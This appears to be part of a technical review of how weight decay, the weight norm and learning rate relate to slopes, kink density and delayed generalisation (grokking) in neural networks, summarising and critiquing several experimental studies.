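Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, developed a theory to connect kinks near the data with slopes. They define local complexity as the average density of kinks at inputs drawn from the data, after adding a little random noise to the biases. The noise matters because a kink either passes through a given point or does not, whereas a noisy kink has a smooth density. Local complexity is then approximately

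Σ average of ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)),

summed over the hidden units that affect the output at x. Here zᵢ(x) is a unit's weighted sum before the bias enters, and ρᵢ is the probability density of the noisy threshold that this sum must exceed. The unit has a kink wherever the two are equal. The factor ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ converts the chance of this into a density per unit of distance in the input space.

Their main result on slopes is a limit on the average slope over the data. Up to constants and some error terms, it is

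average slope ≤ C × local complexity.

C is the largest Lipschitz constant among the parts of the network that run from a hidden layer to the output. Doubling the output weights leaves the kinks where they are but doubles both the average slope and C. Having fewer kinks near the data therefore lowers the limit only if C does not grow enough to offset this. In a classifier trained without weight decay, C may well grow that much. Patel and Montúfar acknowledge that C can change in ways that complicate the relation between kinks and slopes.

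They also bound local complexity in terms of the smallest weight norm that can represent the function. If the norm depends on the decay coefficient λ as Lyu and colleagues derived for late training, the bound is proportional to ln(1/λ), so raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 would halve it. The derivation is informal because the result on the norm requires smooth activation functions, but in experiments, networks trained with more decay typically had lower local complexity.

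Some of that effect could come from how local complexity is defined. The unit ReLU(2x − 2) has its kink at x = 1. If the noise added to its bias has a standard deviation of 1, the kink stays between 0 and 2 about 95% of the time. Halving the weight and bias gives ReLU(x − 1), whose kink is in the same place, but with the same noise, it stays in that range only about 68% of the time. If the data lie between 0 and 2, the halving therefore lowers the local complexity without moving the original kink. This reduction is negligible when the noise is small compared with the spread of the unit's weighted sums.

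The most direct evidence of falling slopes also comes from this study. Patel and Montúfar trained a four-layer network with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images, and the average slope and local complexity dropped late in training. They did not divide the slope by the gaps between scores, so part of the drop in slope could be explained by the scores shrinking overall.

The initial weights may explain why slopes fell here but rose in Khromov and Singh's networks. Patel and Montúfar started with weights of twice the standard size, which makes a four-layer network without biases 16 times as steep. Such a network can start much steeper than the data require and flatten later. Khromov and Singh's small networks started almost flat, so their slopes had little room to fall. The one-input ReLU network of Boursier and colleagues, which became simpler long after fitting its data, also started with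 large weights.

### Does stronger decay lower slopes?

Khromov and Singh trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs with eight weight decay coefficients between 0 and 0.0025. The steepest slope at the training points generally fell as weight decay increased. But they measured the slopes of the network's raw scores, and this network uses batch normalisation, so weight decay may have lowered the slopes mainly by shrinking the output layer's weights, which leaves the network's decisions unchanged.

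Dherin and colleagues tested how an L2 penalty affects geometric complexity, which is the sum of the squared entries of the input Jacobian, averaged over the training points. Under the plain SGD they used, an L2 penalty is equivalent to weight decay.

In experiments, geometric complexity fell as the penalty increased, both in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and in fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST. The MNIST result is more informative about weight decay because these networks had no normalisation layers, which can cancel the effect of the weights' size.

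The strongest MNIST penalty was equivalent to λ = 0.001. With their step size of 0.02, the slow drift along the zero-loss manifold would take about 50,000 steps, and they trained for 100,000. The weakest penalty would have needed about 2.5 million steps, so the drift could have contributed under the strongest penalties but hardly under the weakest. In the main ResNet18 experiment, they compared networks at their highest test accuracy, which may come before or after the networks fit the training data. The comparison does not show whether the penalty smoothed the function after interpolation or changed how the network reached interpolation. They also measured the scores without correcting for their size, which a weight penalty usually reduces.

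Geometric complexity can also fall without weight decay. Higher learning rates lowered it in ResNet18, as in the 2021 experiment by Dherin, Munn and Barrett, but this time the researchers trained the networks to nearly zero loss. Smaller batches also lowered it. Score growth does not readily explain the learning-rate result, because larger steps normally make a classifier's scores grow faster. These runs support the third view better than experiments that stop before the network fits its training data, although larger steps also move the weights farther along the manifold in the same number of updates.

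Liu, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization*, compared weight decay with a penalty meant to limit slopes directly. Their networks take a position and a number t, and output the distance from that position to the surface of a shape. As t changes, the shape gradually turns into another. Unlike a classifier, such a network cannot become smoother just by shrinking its outputs, because they have to match the distances.

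They first tried penalising the slope with respect to t at chosen values. One network learned a cat at t = 0 and a circle at t = 1, with a penalty on the slope at t = 1/3 and t = 2/3. Its output became almost constant in t at those two values, and nearly all the change happened between 0 and 1/3. As in the example with slopes of 0 and 12, flattening the function where the slope was measured made it steeper elsewhere.

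Their alternative penalises an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Each layer has a trainable limit c. Before using the layer's weights, the network scales down any row whose absolute values add up to more than c. The training loss includes a penalty proportional to the product of these limits, so training can lower the bound as far as fitting the data allows. Because the bound holds for every input, moving the function's steep parts between the training points does not avoid the penalty.

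Liu and colleagues report that weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and early stopping all gave less smooth results than this penalty. They compared finished networks and did not follow slopes after the fit. Their result still shows that a network can fit the same kind of data more smoothly than it does with weight decay.

One likely reason is that weight decay penalises the sum of the layers' squared norms, while the bound on the slope is the product of the norms. In a ten-layer network, that product can double while the sum rises by 15%.

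## Delayed generalisation when the weight norm falls and when it rises

Grokking, or generalisation long after a network has fitted its training data, often happens while the weight norm is falling. On one view, weight decay causes both the fall and the generalisation by moving the weights through solutions with zero training loss until they reach one that generalises. If so, the delay should depend on how far and how fast the norm falls, and late generalisation should not happen while the norm rises.

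### Modular addition

Power and colleagues first described grokking in 2022, on small arithmetic tasks. Modular addition has become the standard example. The network must find the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 97, there are 9,409 possible pairs, and the network might be trained on half of them. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 follows 3.

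A network that only memorises the training pairs gets about 1% of the other pairs right. To do better, it needs a rule that covers every pair. Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a transformer solved the task by placing the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock, and adding their angles. Angles wrap around after a full turn, just as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so the network doesn't have to calculate the remainder separately.

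The delay depends partly on how researchers encode the numbers. They usually give each number its own input unit, which makes memorising easy. When Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a random 14-digit binary code, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together without any regularisation.

Modular addition is a poor test of smoothness because there are no inputs between the symbols for 3 and 4. Accuracy therefore does not depend on how gradually the output changes between them. A link between norm and delay on this task would support the first view's account of the weights, but not its claim about slopes.

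### The norm at which a network generalises

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by comparing training and test loss at different weight norms. They trained networks at many fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm constant. The final training loss is high below some critical norm and close to zero above it, so its plot against the norm is L-shaped. The plot of the test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point near the critical norm.

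A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data at a norm where the test loss is still high. If nothing else moves the weights, the norm stays there. Weight decay shrinks the norm from its initial value w₀ to the critical value w_c in about ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. The test loss falls as the norm approaches w_c. A network that starts with small weights reaches a good fit without first having to shrink them.

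Liu and colleagues first tested this on a network that learned to imitate another network of the same design from 100 examples. With initial weights of half the standard size, it generalised quickly whatever the strength of weight decay, λ. With weights of twice the standard size, it failed to generalise without decay, generalised late with λ = 0.03 and much sooner with λ = 1. The test loss was lowest near the standard size, so from twice that size the norm had to fall by about half. At their step size of 0.0003, decay acting directly on the weights would take about 77,000 steps to halve the norm with λ = 0.03 and 2,300 with λ = 1. In the experiment, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to λ, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on it.

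Large initial weights also produced delays on more ordinary data. The researchers trained a network on 1,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, and its test accuracy rose long after it had fitted those images. Another network, trained to classify film reviews, started with weights six times the standard size. It fitted 1,000 reviews within 100 steps but began to generalise only around step 1,000. More training data weakened the effect, because networks could then generalise over a wider range of weight norms.

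Delayed generalisation did not always require weight decay. A network trained without decay to predict a property of molecules started with weights three times the standard size, and its test loss dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps. On MNIST, networks with very weak decay generalised sooner than the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues suggest that training itself provides some regularisation in such cases.

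On modular addition, networks generalise long after they fit the training data, even with standard initial weights. Liu and colleagues argue that a network needs larger weights to memorise pairs of arbitrary symbols than to use a good representation of the numbers. In a transformer trained with λ = 1, the norm rose while the network memorised, peaked, and then fell below its initial value as the network generalised.

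They then started the transformer at 0.8 times its standard norm and held the norm there throughout training. Training and test accuracy rose almost together. This supports their claim that a high norm delays generalisation, and it is stronger evidence than a plot of the norm over time because they controlled the norm directly. It also shows that a network can generalise without its norm falling. The run combined smaller initial weights with a fixed norm, so it does not show which of the two removed the delay. Experiments in the next section test this more precisely by clamping the norm at different values.

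Each point on the U-shaped curve is the test loss of one fit, and other fits with the same norm may generalise better or worse, so the curve doesn't show that the norm determines the test loss. Liu and colleagues describe the U shape as common in experiments rather than universal.

### Predicting the length of the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, developed this idea into a formula. Up to a constant factor, they predict that

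delay ≈ (1/(ηλ)) × ln(‖θ_fit‖²/‖θ_gen‖²),

where ‖θ_fit‖ is the norm when the network has fitted its training data and ‖θ_gen‖ is the norm after it has generalised. They trained one-layer transformers with AdamW on addition modulo 97, using half of the pairs, a learning rate of 0.001 and ten random starting points for each value of λ.

| λ | Runs that generalised | Average step | Squared norm at the fit | Squared norm afterwards |
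|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 |

Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0, the formula works fairly well. The step counts in the table include the time taken to fit the training data. Without it, the delay fell from about 12,100 steps to about 1,000, close to the predicted factor of ten. Truong and colleagues also multiplied each delay by λ and divided it by the logarithm in the formula, which should give a constant. The results were 625, 530, 447 and 434. Decay alone would give 500, because the squared norm shrinks twice as fast as the norm. The delays are therefore close to the time decay alone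 would need to shrink the weights by the observed amount.

Part of this agreement is automatic. If a norm shrinks at a known exponential rate, the time between any two of its values can be calculated from those values, whether or not the shrinking causes the network to generalise. Predicting the delay before the network generalises is a harder test. The researchers did this for 60 runs with identical settings by estimating the final norm from the decline just after the fit, and their predictions were wrong by 35% on average. The delays had a standard deviation of only about 19%, so someone who knew the average delay for these settings could have predicted better by guessing it every time.

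The runs at the two ends of the sweep failed to generalise for different reasons. Those with λ = 0.001 and 0.01 stopped after 15,000 steps, but scaling up the delay at λ = 0.1 suggests that they would have needed about 1.2 million and 120,000 steps respectively, so they do not show that weak decay prevents generalisation. At λ = 5.0, decay was too strong for the network to memorise its training data.

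The three successful runs at λ = 2.0 are harder to explain, because the average norm hardly changed. Truong and colleagues prove that generalisation can be delayed only if the norm is higher when the network fits its training data than after it generalises. However, the proof assumes that a high norm keeps the test loss high, so it doesn't rule out delays with other causes.

In other experiments, the delay varied much more than the formula predicts. When the modulus increased from 53 to 127, the predicted delay fell by 40% and the measured delay by 72%. At modulus 97, the delay was 3.5 times as long for multiplication as for addition, although the logarithm in the formula was only about 20% larger. Reducing the learning rate by a factor of 20 made generalisation take about 120 times as long. The shrinking norm may set a basic timescale, but something else must account for much of this variation.

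### Late generalisation while the norm rises

A model with two weights can generalise late while its norm rises. Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the true rule is x₂, and the only training example has input (1, 2) and answer 2. Training from zero weights first reaches (0.4, 0.8), the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Weak weight decay would leave the weights almost exactly there.

An L1 penalty instead adds β(|w₁| + |w₂|) to the loss, which favours weights that are exactly zero. It slowly moves the weights along the line of perfect fits to (0, 1), where the model matches the true rule. The sum |w₁| + |w₂| falls from 1.2 to 1, but the weight norm rises from 0.89 to 1. In this linear model the norm equals the local slope, so the function becomes steeper as it generalises. For small β, the move takes about 1/(ηβ) steps, so a weak penalty causes a long delay.

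Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, prove a much more general version. For many kinds of penalty, and under certain conditions on the loss at the starting point, training first fits the data and then lowers the penalty over a time proportional to 1/(ηβ). If fits with a low penalty generalise well, the network therefore generalises some time after it has fitted the data.

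In one experiment, the model had to recover 100 weights, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With an L1 penalty, it fitted the measurements first and found the correct weights much later. With weight decay alone and large initial weights, the error also dropped late and suddenly as the norm fell, but the model never found the correct weights.

Notsawo and colleagues found similar delays when they trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 97 with either an L1 penalty or a penalty on the sum of the weight matrices' singular values, which favours low rank. With the L1 penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose even though the network generalised. Other penalties can therefore replace weight decay on this task, which provided much of the evidence for weight decay's role.

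Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers without a penalty, using a modified loss that avoids the rounding errors described earlier. With this loss, the networks generalised late on three standard tasks while their weight norms rose. On one of these tasks, modular addition with 40% of the pairs used for training, test accuracy stayed at chance with the usual loss. The modified loss was probably not essential, since the network that Barron and colleagues trained without decay also generalised once they had corrected the rounding.

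Barron and colleagues also show that rounding errors can make the weight norm misleading in long runs. In networks that normalise their activations before the output layer, each loss spike caused by rounding enlarges the weights. Without weight decay, the larger weights slow later learning much as a lower learning rate would, which can help the network generalise. Rounding errors can therefore cause both a rising norm and better test accuracy.

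Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report that transformers trained with Adam and no weight decay generalised while their norms rose continuously. These networks were trained partly on the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already generalised on addition or subtraction with a different modulus. Without the teacher, networks trained on 30% of the pairs generalised with weight decay but did not generalise within 15,000 steps without it. The experiment shows that a network can reach a generalising solution while its norm rises, but it is weaker evidence that a network can find one without weight decay or a teacher.

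Golechha reported in 2024 that image and text classifiers can also generalise late at weight norms outside the range that the norm-based explanation predicts. In those experiments, other measures, such as the number of inactive units, tracked late generalisation more closely than the norm did. This casts doubt on the norm as a general predictor, but the correlations don't show that the other measures cause late generalisation either.

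The norm need not fall even under strong weight decay. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, again trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with λ = 1.0 and a learning rate of 0.001, but on only 20% of the pairs. The networks fitted these pairs within about 500 steps and generalised at step 14,360 on average. Between those points, the norm rose and then levelled off. Decay alone would have shrunk the weights about a millionfold in that time, so the loss gradient must have balanced the decay. The delay therefore cannot simply be the time that decay needed to shrink the weights, contrary to the same group's formula.

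### Features, efficient circuits and entropy

Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking happens when a network moves from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, the network's internal features hardly change and its behaviour is nearly linear, as Lyu and colleagues described for large initial weights. In rich training, the network learns new features. If the initial features suit the training examples but not the underlying rule, the network fits the data early and generalises only once its features have changed.

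They showed this with a two-layer network that learned a polynomial by plain gradient descent, without regularisation. They controlled the rate of feature learning by scaling the network's output. When the output is multiplied by a large constant, a smaller change in the weights has the same effect, so training becomes lazier even though the initial weight norm is the same. An explanation based only on the norm does not predict this change. The lazy-to-rich account can also explain the delays in *Omnigrok*, since large initial weights also make training lazy.

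Learning new features can cause late generalisation outside neural networks. Truong and colleagues cite Mallinar and colleagues, who found grokking on modular arithmetic in a kernel method that learns features without gradient descent. A falling weight norm cannot explain this result because the method has no network weights.

Varma and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2023, in which two circuits, or parts of a network, compete. Both fit the training data, one by memorising the examples and the other by applying the general rule. The network learns the general circuit more slowly, but that circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger scores for the same weight norm. Weight decay then gradually shifts the network towards the general circuit.

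A memorising circuit needs more weight for each additional example, while a circuit for the general rule does not. There should therefore be a critical amount of training data at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues confirmed two consequences of this. Networks trained on about this amount generalised late and only partially, and networks that had already generalised lost the ability when training continued on too little data. The norm-separation formula does not predict the second effect.

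One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same scores or the same loss with a smaller norm. A network can switch to a more efficient circuit and still increase its norm if its scores grow enough. Lyu and Li's normalised margin can likewise improve while the weights grow without limit. Singh and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that their rising norms refute the circuit account. The rising norms do show that efficiency can improve without weight decay or a fall in the total norm.

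In the spectral entropy study, Truong and colleagues look at the network's activations instead of its weights. They take the activations just before the output layer for 512 training examples and calculate the share of the variance, pₖ, along each of the d principal directions. The normalised spectral entropy is

−Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln d.

The entropy is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all directions and 0 if a single direction contains all of it. In the networks studied, which had d = 128, it fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time the network generalised. An even spread over 44 directions would give 0.78, and an even spread over 19 would give 0.61.

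Entropy began to fall before generalisation in all ten runs, by about 1,000 steps on average. The distance of the entropy from 0.61 explained about half the variance in the time remaining until generalisation, while the weight norm explained only 7%. But 0.61 is the average entropy at generalisation, and individual runs ranged from 0.58 to 0.65, so some must have generalised before they reached the supposed threshold.

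To test whether entropy affects the delay, the researchers mixed 10% of another example's activations into each example's during training, which slowed the fall in entropy. The networks generalised at step 19,420 on average, compared with 14,360 without mixing. When the researchers also rescaled the weights to match the norm in the original runs, 28 of 30 runs generalised, at step 22,664 on average. Networks with similar norms can therefore generalise after very different delays. But mixing also gives the network conflicting information about each example, which could slow learning for reasons unrelated to entropy.

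Low entropy does not guarantee generalisation. In a fully connected network trained on modulus 41, entropy fell to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues suggest that such networks are not predisposed to learn the right features, but this cannot be a general limitation, because the fully connected networks of Prieto and colleagues and of Notsawo and colleagues did learn modular addition. Entropy may be a useful sign that a transformer is about to generalise, but it does not explain what makes the final features right.

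### Decay, a falling norm or some pressure towards simplicity

Three claims about grokking are easy to confuse: that it requires weight decay, that it requires a falling weight norm, and that it requires some pressure towards simple solutions.

The evidence contradicts the claim that late generalisation requires weight decay. Networks have generalised late without it on molecules, polynomials and modular arithmetic. The modular arithmetic result is especially important because decay had seemed essential there. Decay can still make a large practical difference. Without it, Lyu and colleagues' network had to train for an extremely long time before it generalised, and many shorter experiments would have ended before then.

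Delayed generalisation does not require a falling norm either. The runs with an L1 penalty and those with the modified loss are the clearest counterexamples, because the norm rose and no teacher supplied the solution. In the transformers trained on 20% of the pairs, the norm did not fall despite weight decay. A falling norm is still a reasonable explanation when the initial weights are much larger than a good solution needs, or when memorising takes larger weights than the general rule. Both conditions are common in grokking experiments, which may be why the norm seemed more important than it is.

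Only a weak form of the claim about simplicity holds. After the network has fitted its data, something must keep moving it towards solutions that generalise. This can be an explicit penalty, the loss itself (cross-entropy can keep falling as the margin grows), or the way the model represents its weights. Notsawo and colleagues found that writing each weight as a product of several factors, all starting near zero, was enough to recover sparse solutions without a penalty.

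This does not prove that such a pressure is necessary. Millidge suggested in 2022 that a network could reach a generalising solution by wandering at random among the solutions that fit the training data perfectly, and Liu and colleagues say that their results do not rule this out. The claim that the pressure is necessary is also hard to test if researchers decide which kind of simplicity mattered only after the network has generalised. The sparse-recovery experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew that most of the true weights were zero, so they could predict in advance that an L1 penalty would succeed where weight decay failed.

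The kind of simplicity that helps a network generalise depends on the task and need not be smoothness. In the two-weight example, the penalty that leads to the true rule makes the function steeper. Weight decay keeps the function at the gentlest slope that fits the data and never leads to the true rule.

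## Experiments that hold the norm fixed or change when decay acts

Late generalisation does not require a falling norm, but the norm could still affect how long generalisation takes. Experiments that set the norm directly can test whether it affects this delay or only changes alongside the real cause.

### Holding the norm at a chosen value

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 using 40% of the pairs. Each network turned the two numbers into trainable embeddings and passed them through one hidden layer of 256 units. They first let the norm vary freely under AdamW with weight decay λ = 1. The norm rose while the networks memorised the training pairs and then fell, and test accuracy reached 90% when it was near 55. The norm at which accuracy reached 90% hardly changed when they varied the share of pairs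 used for training from 30% to 65%. With λ = 3, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the time to generalise sevenfold, but the norm at which the networks generalised stayed close to 49.

That looks like a threshold. To test it, they waited until a network had memorised its pairs and then rescaled all its weights by a common factor after every step. This clamp held the norm at between 0.85 and 1.30 times its usual value at generalisation. They ran each condition from 16 random starting points, with these median numbers of steps to generalise:

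| Held norm | Multiple of usual value | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at every fixed norm tested, so they don't have to reach a norm of 55 to do so. But at a learning rate of 0.001, raising the norm about 1.5-fold made them take almost 19 times as long to generalise. Increasing the learning rate eightfold cut the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

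A finer sweep showed that the time grew exponentially between 0.85 and 1.25 times the usual norm:

time to generalise ∝ e^(7.6ρ),

where ρ is the held norm divided by its usual value at generalisation. Each increase of 0.1 in ρ roughly doubles the time. At ρ = 1.30 the time was about 30% shorter than the formula predicts. An exponent of about 7.5 also fitted four moduli between 41 and 71. With modulus 31, networks held at ρ = 0.85 memorised their pairs but did not generalise in the time allowed, perhaps because their weights were too small to represent a good solution.

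No network at ρ = 1.30 generalised within 20,000 steps at the lowest learning rate, but most did by 30,000. A shorter experiment would have suggested that a high norm prevents generalisation altogether. In an earlier paper from the same group, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) either froze the norm or switched off weight decay as soon as a network had memorised its data. None of these six runs generalised, while all three ordinary runs did. The researchers concluded that the norm has to fall, but the frozen networks may have needed much longer. Their weights had turned by only about 12 degrees since memorisation, compared with about 47 degrees by the time ordinary networks generalised.

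The exponential law is compatible with the norm-separation formula, in which Truong and colleagues relate the delay in free training to the logarithm of the norm ratio, because a freely trained network does not stay at a high norm for long. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, decay alone would bring the norm from 1.30 times its usual value down to that value in about 260 steps, whereas a network held at the higher norm needs about 28,000 steps to generalise.

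For the same reason, rescaling the weights once has little effect. When the researchers set the norm once to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the value it usually has at generalisation, then let training continue freely, the time to generalise stayed within about 15% of normal. Networks clamped at their usual norm took about as long to generalise as free ones, so the repeated rescaling did not itself cause the delay.

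The clamp also cancels weight decay almost completely, because decay multiplies every weight by the same factor and the clamp immediately reverses that. Decay then has the same effect as changing the learning rate by less than 1%. With the norm fixed, the loss can fall only if the weights change direction, which is the change that matters according to the second view.

Truong and colleagues argue, based on free runs with λ of 1 or more, that weight decay cannot reproduce the long delays at high norms because it only lowers the norm. But in their runs with λ = 0.3, networks generalised at a norm of about 63, the same as the clamp at ρ = 1.15, so weaker decay can reach at least part of the high-norm range.

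The clamp had an even larger effect on a one-layer attention model. Raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.15 increased the median time from 718 to 73,966 steps, about a hundredfold. This model had no layer normalisation, which rescales each example's activations to a standard size. In a version with layer normalisation, clamping any one group of weights increased the time by a factor of about two at most. The total norm at generalisation varied much more between settings, and only the norm of the final matrix, which sets the size of the scores, stayed nearly constant.

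The results were also weaker on sparse parity, a task where the answer depends on whether a few relevant bits contain an odd number of ones. Holding the norm high delayed generalisation, but no more than weaker decay did at the same norm.

### Larger steps at the same norm

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, instead attribute grokking to the effective learning rate, which rises when the norm falls. They trained small transformers on 20% of the pairs in addition modulo 117, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay.

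In some runs, Lyle and colleagues periodically rescaled the weights to their initial norm. Without layer normalisation, these networks generalised quickly from every starting point, whereas networks whose norm was free to change needed strong decay to do so. They conclude that the relative size of the updates matters, not the norm on its own. But rescaling also stops the norm from rising during memorisation, which keeps the scores smaller. The result is therefore also consistent with the clamp experiments and with the *Omnigrok* run that removed the delay by holding the norm slightly below its standard initial value.

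Changing the learning rate while controlling the norm is a cleaner test. The researchers trained a transformer with layer normalisation at a learning rate too low for it to generalise, then raised the rate at a time they chose. Raising it to 0.01 triggered generalisation, even several hundred thousand steps into training, but raising it to 0.001 did not. At the higher rate, many more of the network's hidden units switched between active and inactive on the training examples, which indicates that its features were changing.

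Large relative updates alone were not enough. With layer normalisation, networks with rescaled weights did not generalise at all until Lyle and colleagues applied decay to the normalisation layers' trainable scale parameters. They explain that normalisation had made the inputs to attention too large, so attention concentrated on too few positions and became hard to train, much like the saturated attention in section 4. Shrinking the scale parameters helped by spreading attention more evenly, rather than by changing the relative size of the updates.

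### Relative step size or output scale?

The clamp experiments can test whether the effective learning rate explains the effect of the norm. Adam's updates have a roughly fixed length, so raising the norm 1.5-fold makes each update about 1.5 times smaller relative to the weights. An eightfold change in the learning rate changes this ratio far more but altered the time to generalise at most 3.2-fold, so the smaller change from raising the norm cannot explain a 19-fold delay.

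Two entries in the table also show that relative step size is not decisive. Updates are about 30% larger relative to the weights at a norm of 71.0 and a learning rate of 0.002 than at a norm of 46.4 and a learning rate of 0.001. The first setting took more than 15 times as long, though it should have been slightly faster if relative step size were decisive.

The clamp also changes the scale of the output. The network has three weight matrices in sequence, so its scores grow roughly as the cube of the norm. The relation is not exact because the network has biases and uses a smooth variant of ReLU. For the same weight direction, scores at the highest held norm would be about 3.6 times as large as at the lowest. A gap of 5 between the correct score and the highest incorrect score would grow to about 18, and with two classes the loss would fall from 0.007 to about 0.00000002. A gap of 18 is above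 the limit of 16.6 at which Barron and colleagues found that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the loss to zero. Adam can compensate for small gradients, but it cannot do so once they have vanished.

Larger scores could therefore slow learning much more than smaller relative updates do. The attention model without layer normalisation supports this explanation. Its longest path from input to output passes through more weight matrices, so its scores should grow faster with the norm. Its delay did depend on the norm about twice as steeply, which smaller relative updates don't obviously explain.

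*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) provides more direct evidence that output scale matters. Howe trained a transformer without layer normalisation on addition modulo 97, and added a second loss that pulled together the internal activations of examples with the same answer. This raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, yet 22 of 30 networks generalised within 50,000 epochs. Howe then trained 15 networks on the ordinary loss alone, while forcing their norms to follow the ones recorded in the first experiment, and none generalised. Their scores grew to around 10,000 and they assigned probabilities above 99% to their predictions, compared with about 60–70% for the networks with the second loss.

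The same high norms thus had very different effects depending on how large the scores became. But keeping the scores small was not enough to make a network generalise. When Howe made the second loss group the examples at random, the probabilities again stayed near 60–70%, but none of 20 networks generalised. When it grouped examples by the difference of the two numbers instead of their sum, 14 of 15 did. A network can represent differences with the same periodic features as sums, so the second loss may have helped it learn useful features even though the grouping was wrong for the task.

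In networks with layer normalisation, most weights are close to scale-invariant, so rescaling them barely changes the size of the scores. Their norm acts mainly through the effective learning rate. This would explain why raising the learning rate worked for Lyle and colleagues in such a network, while clamping groups of weights had little effect in the normalised attention model. The norm can therefore cause the delay, but the quantity it acts through depends on the architecture.

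The clamp study recorded accuracy, norms and the periodic structure of the embeddings, and Lyle and colleagues recorded changes in features and active units. Neither measured input slopes. Networks clamped at a high norm probably had steeper scores, but that does not show that steepness caused the delay. Testing this would require varying the slopes separately from the size of the scores, which none of the experiments did.

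### Decay that starts late or stops early

If weight decay helps by moving the weights after interpolation, it should still help when it starts late. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tested this in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* using image classifiers, mainly ResNet-18 and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied when decay was active during training, which lasted 200 epochs, or slightly longer when decay started very late.

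Removing weight decay after about 100 epochs barely changed test accuracy, although the weight norm then changed considerably. Starting decay late was much worse. On CIFAR-10, test error was about 5% with decay throughout and about 7% when decay began at epoch 50. Starting even later was no better than training without decay.

They also trained networks with decay applied for only 50 epochs. Compared with no decay, this raised test accuracy by 1.92 percentage points when decay began at epoch 0, by 1.39 points at epoch 25 and by 0.24 points at epoch 50. The networks with decay from epoch 0 generalised better than those with decay from epoch 50 despite ending with larger norms, so the final norm cannot explain the benefit.

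The effective learning rate explains part of the timing effect. Early decay raised this rate during the first epochs, when it seemed to matter most. The rate's average over the first 100 epochs had a correlation of 0.96 with test accuracy, but its average over the last 100 also had a high correlation, 0.85. The timing results were similar without batch normalisation, so scale-invariant layers cannot be the whole explanation. Golatkar and colleagues propose that early decay moves the network towards a region with many good solutions, and that which one training then reaches matters little.

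The learning-rate schedule complicates the comparison because decay acts in proportion to the learning rate. In the main experiments, the rate fell by 3% per epoch, to about a fifth of its initial value by epoch 50 and a twentieth by epoch 100. With the ResNet-18 settings, including momentum, decay acting alone could shrink the weights by about 75% if it started at epoch 50, but by only about 25% if it started at epoch 100. The start at epoch 50 is therefore better evidence of what sustained decay could do than the later starts, which provide little evidence. An experiment with a constant learning rate of 0.001 was inconclusive because the networks did not converge.

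Larger steps late in training can sometimes undo a poor start. Lyle and colleagues trained image classifiers on 10% or 50% of CIFAR-10 before giving them the full data set, which often leaves a network worse than one trained on all the data from the beginning. With the weight norm controlled, raising the learning rate again when the new data arrived removed the disadvantage. Early training may therefore have lasting effects partly because later updates are usually too small to reverse them.

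Feng, Zhang and Tu (2022) offer another reason why late decay may do little in *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization*. Their method treats a change in a layer's input as an equivalent change in its weights. If a unit multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 3, changing the input to 2.2 raises the product from 6 to 6.6, as would raising the weight to 3.3 instead. If the weight were 1, the same change in input would match a weight increase of only 0.1.

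For each test image, Feng and colleagues found the nearest training image of the same class and calculated the smallest weight change in one layer that would have the same effect as replacing one image with the other. The gap between test and training loss depends on the size of these equivalent weight changes and on how sharply the loss rises in their direction. In their experiments, weight decay made the equivalent changes smaller but hardly affected sharpness, while larger learning rates did the reverse.

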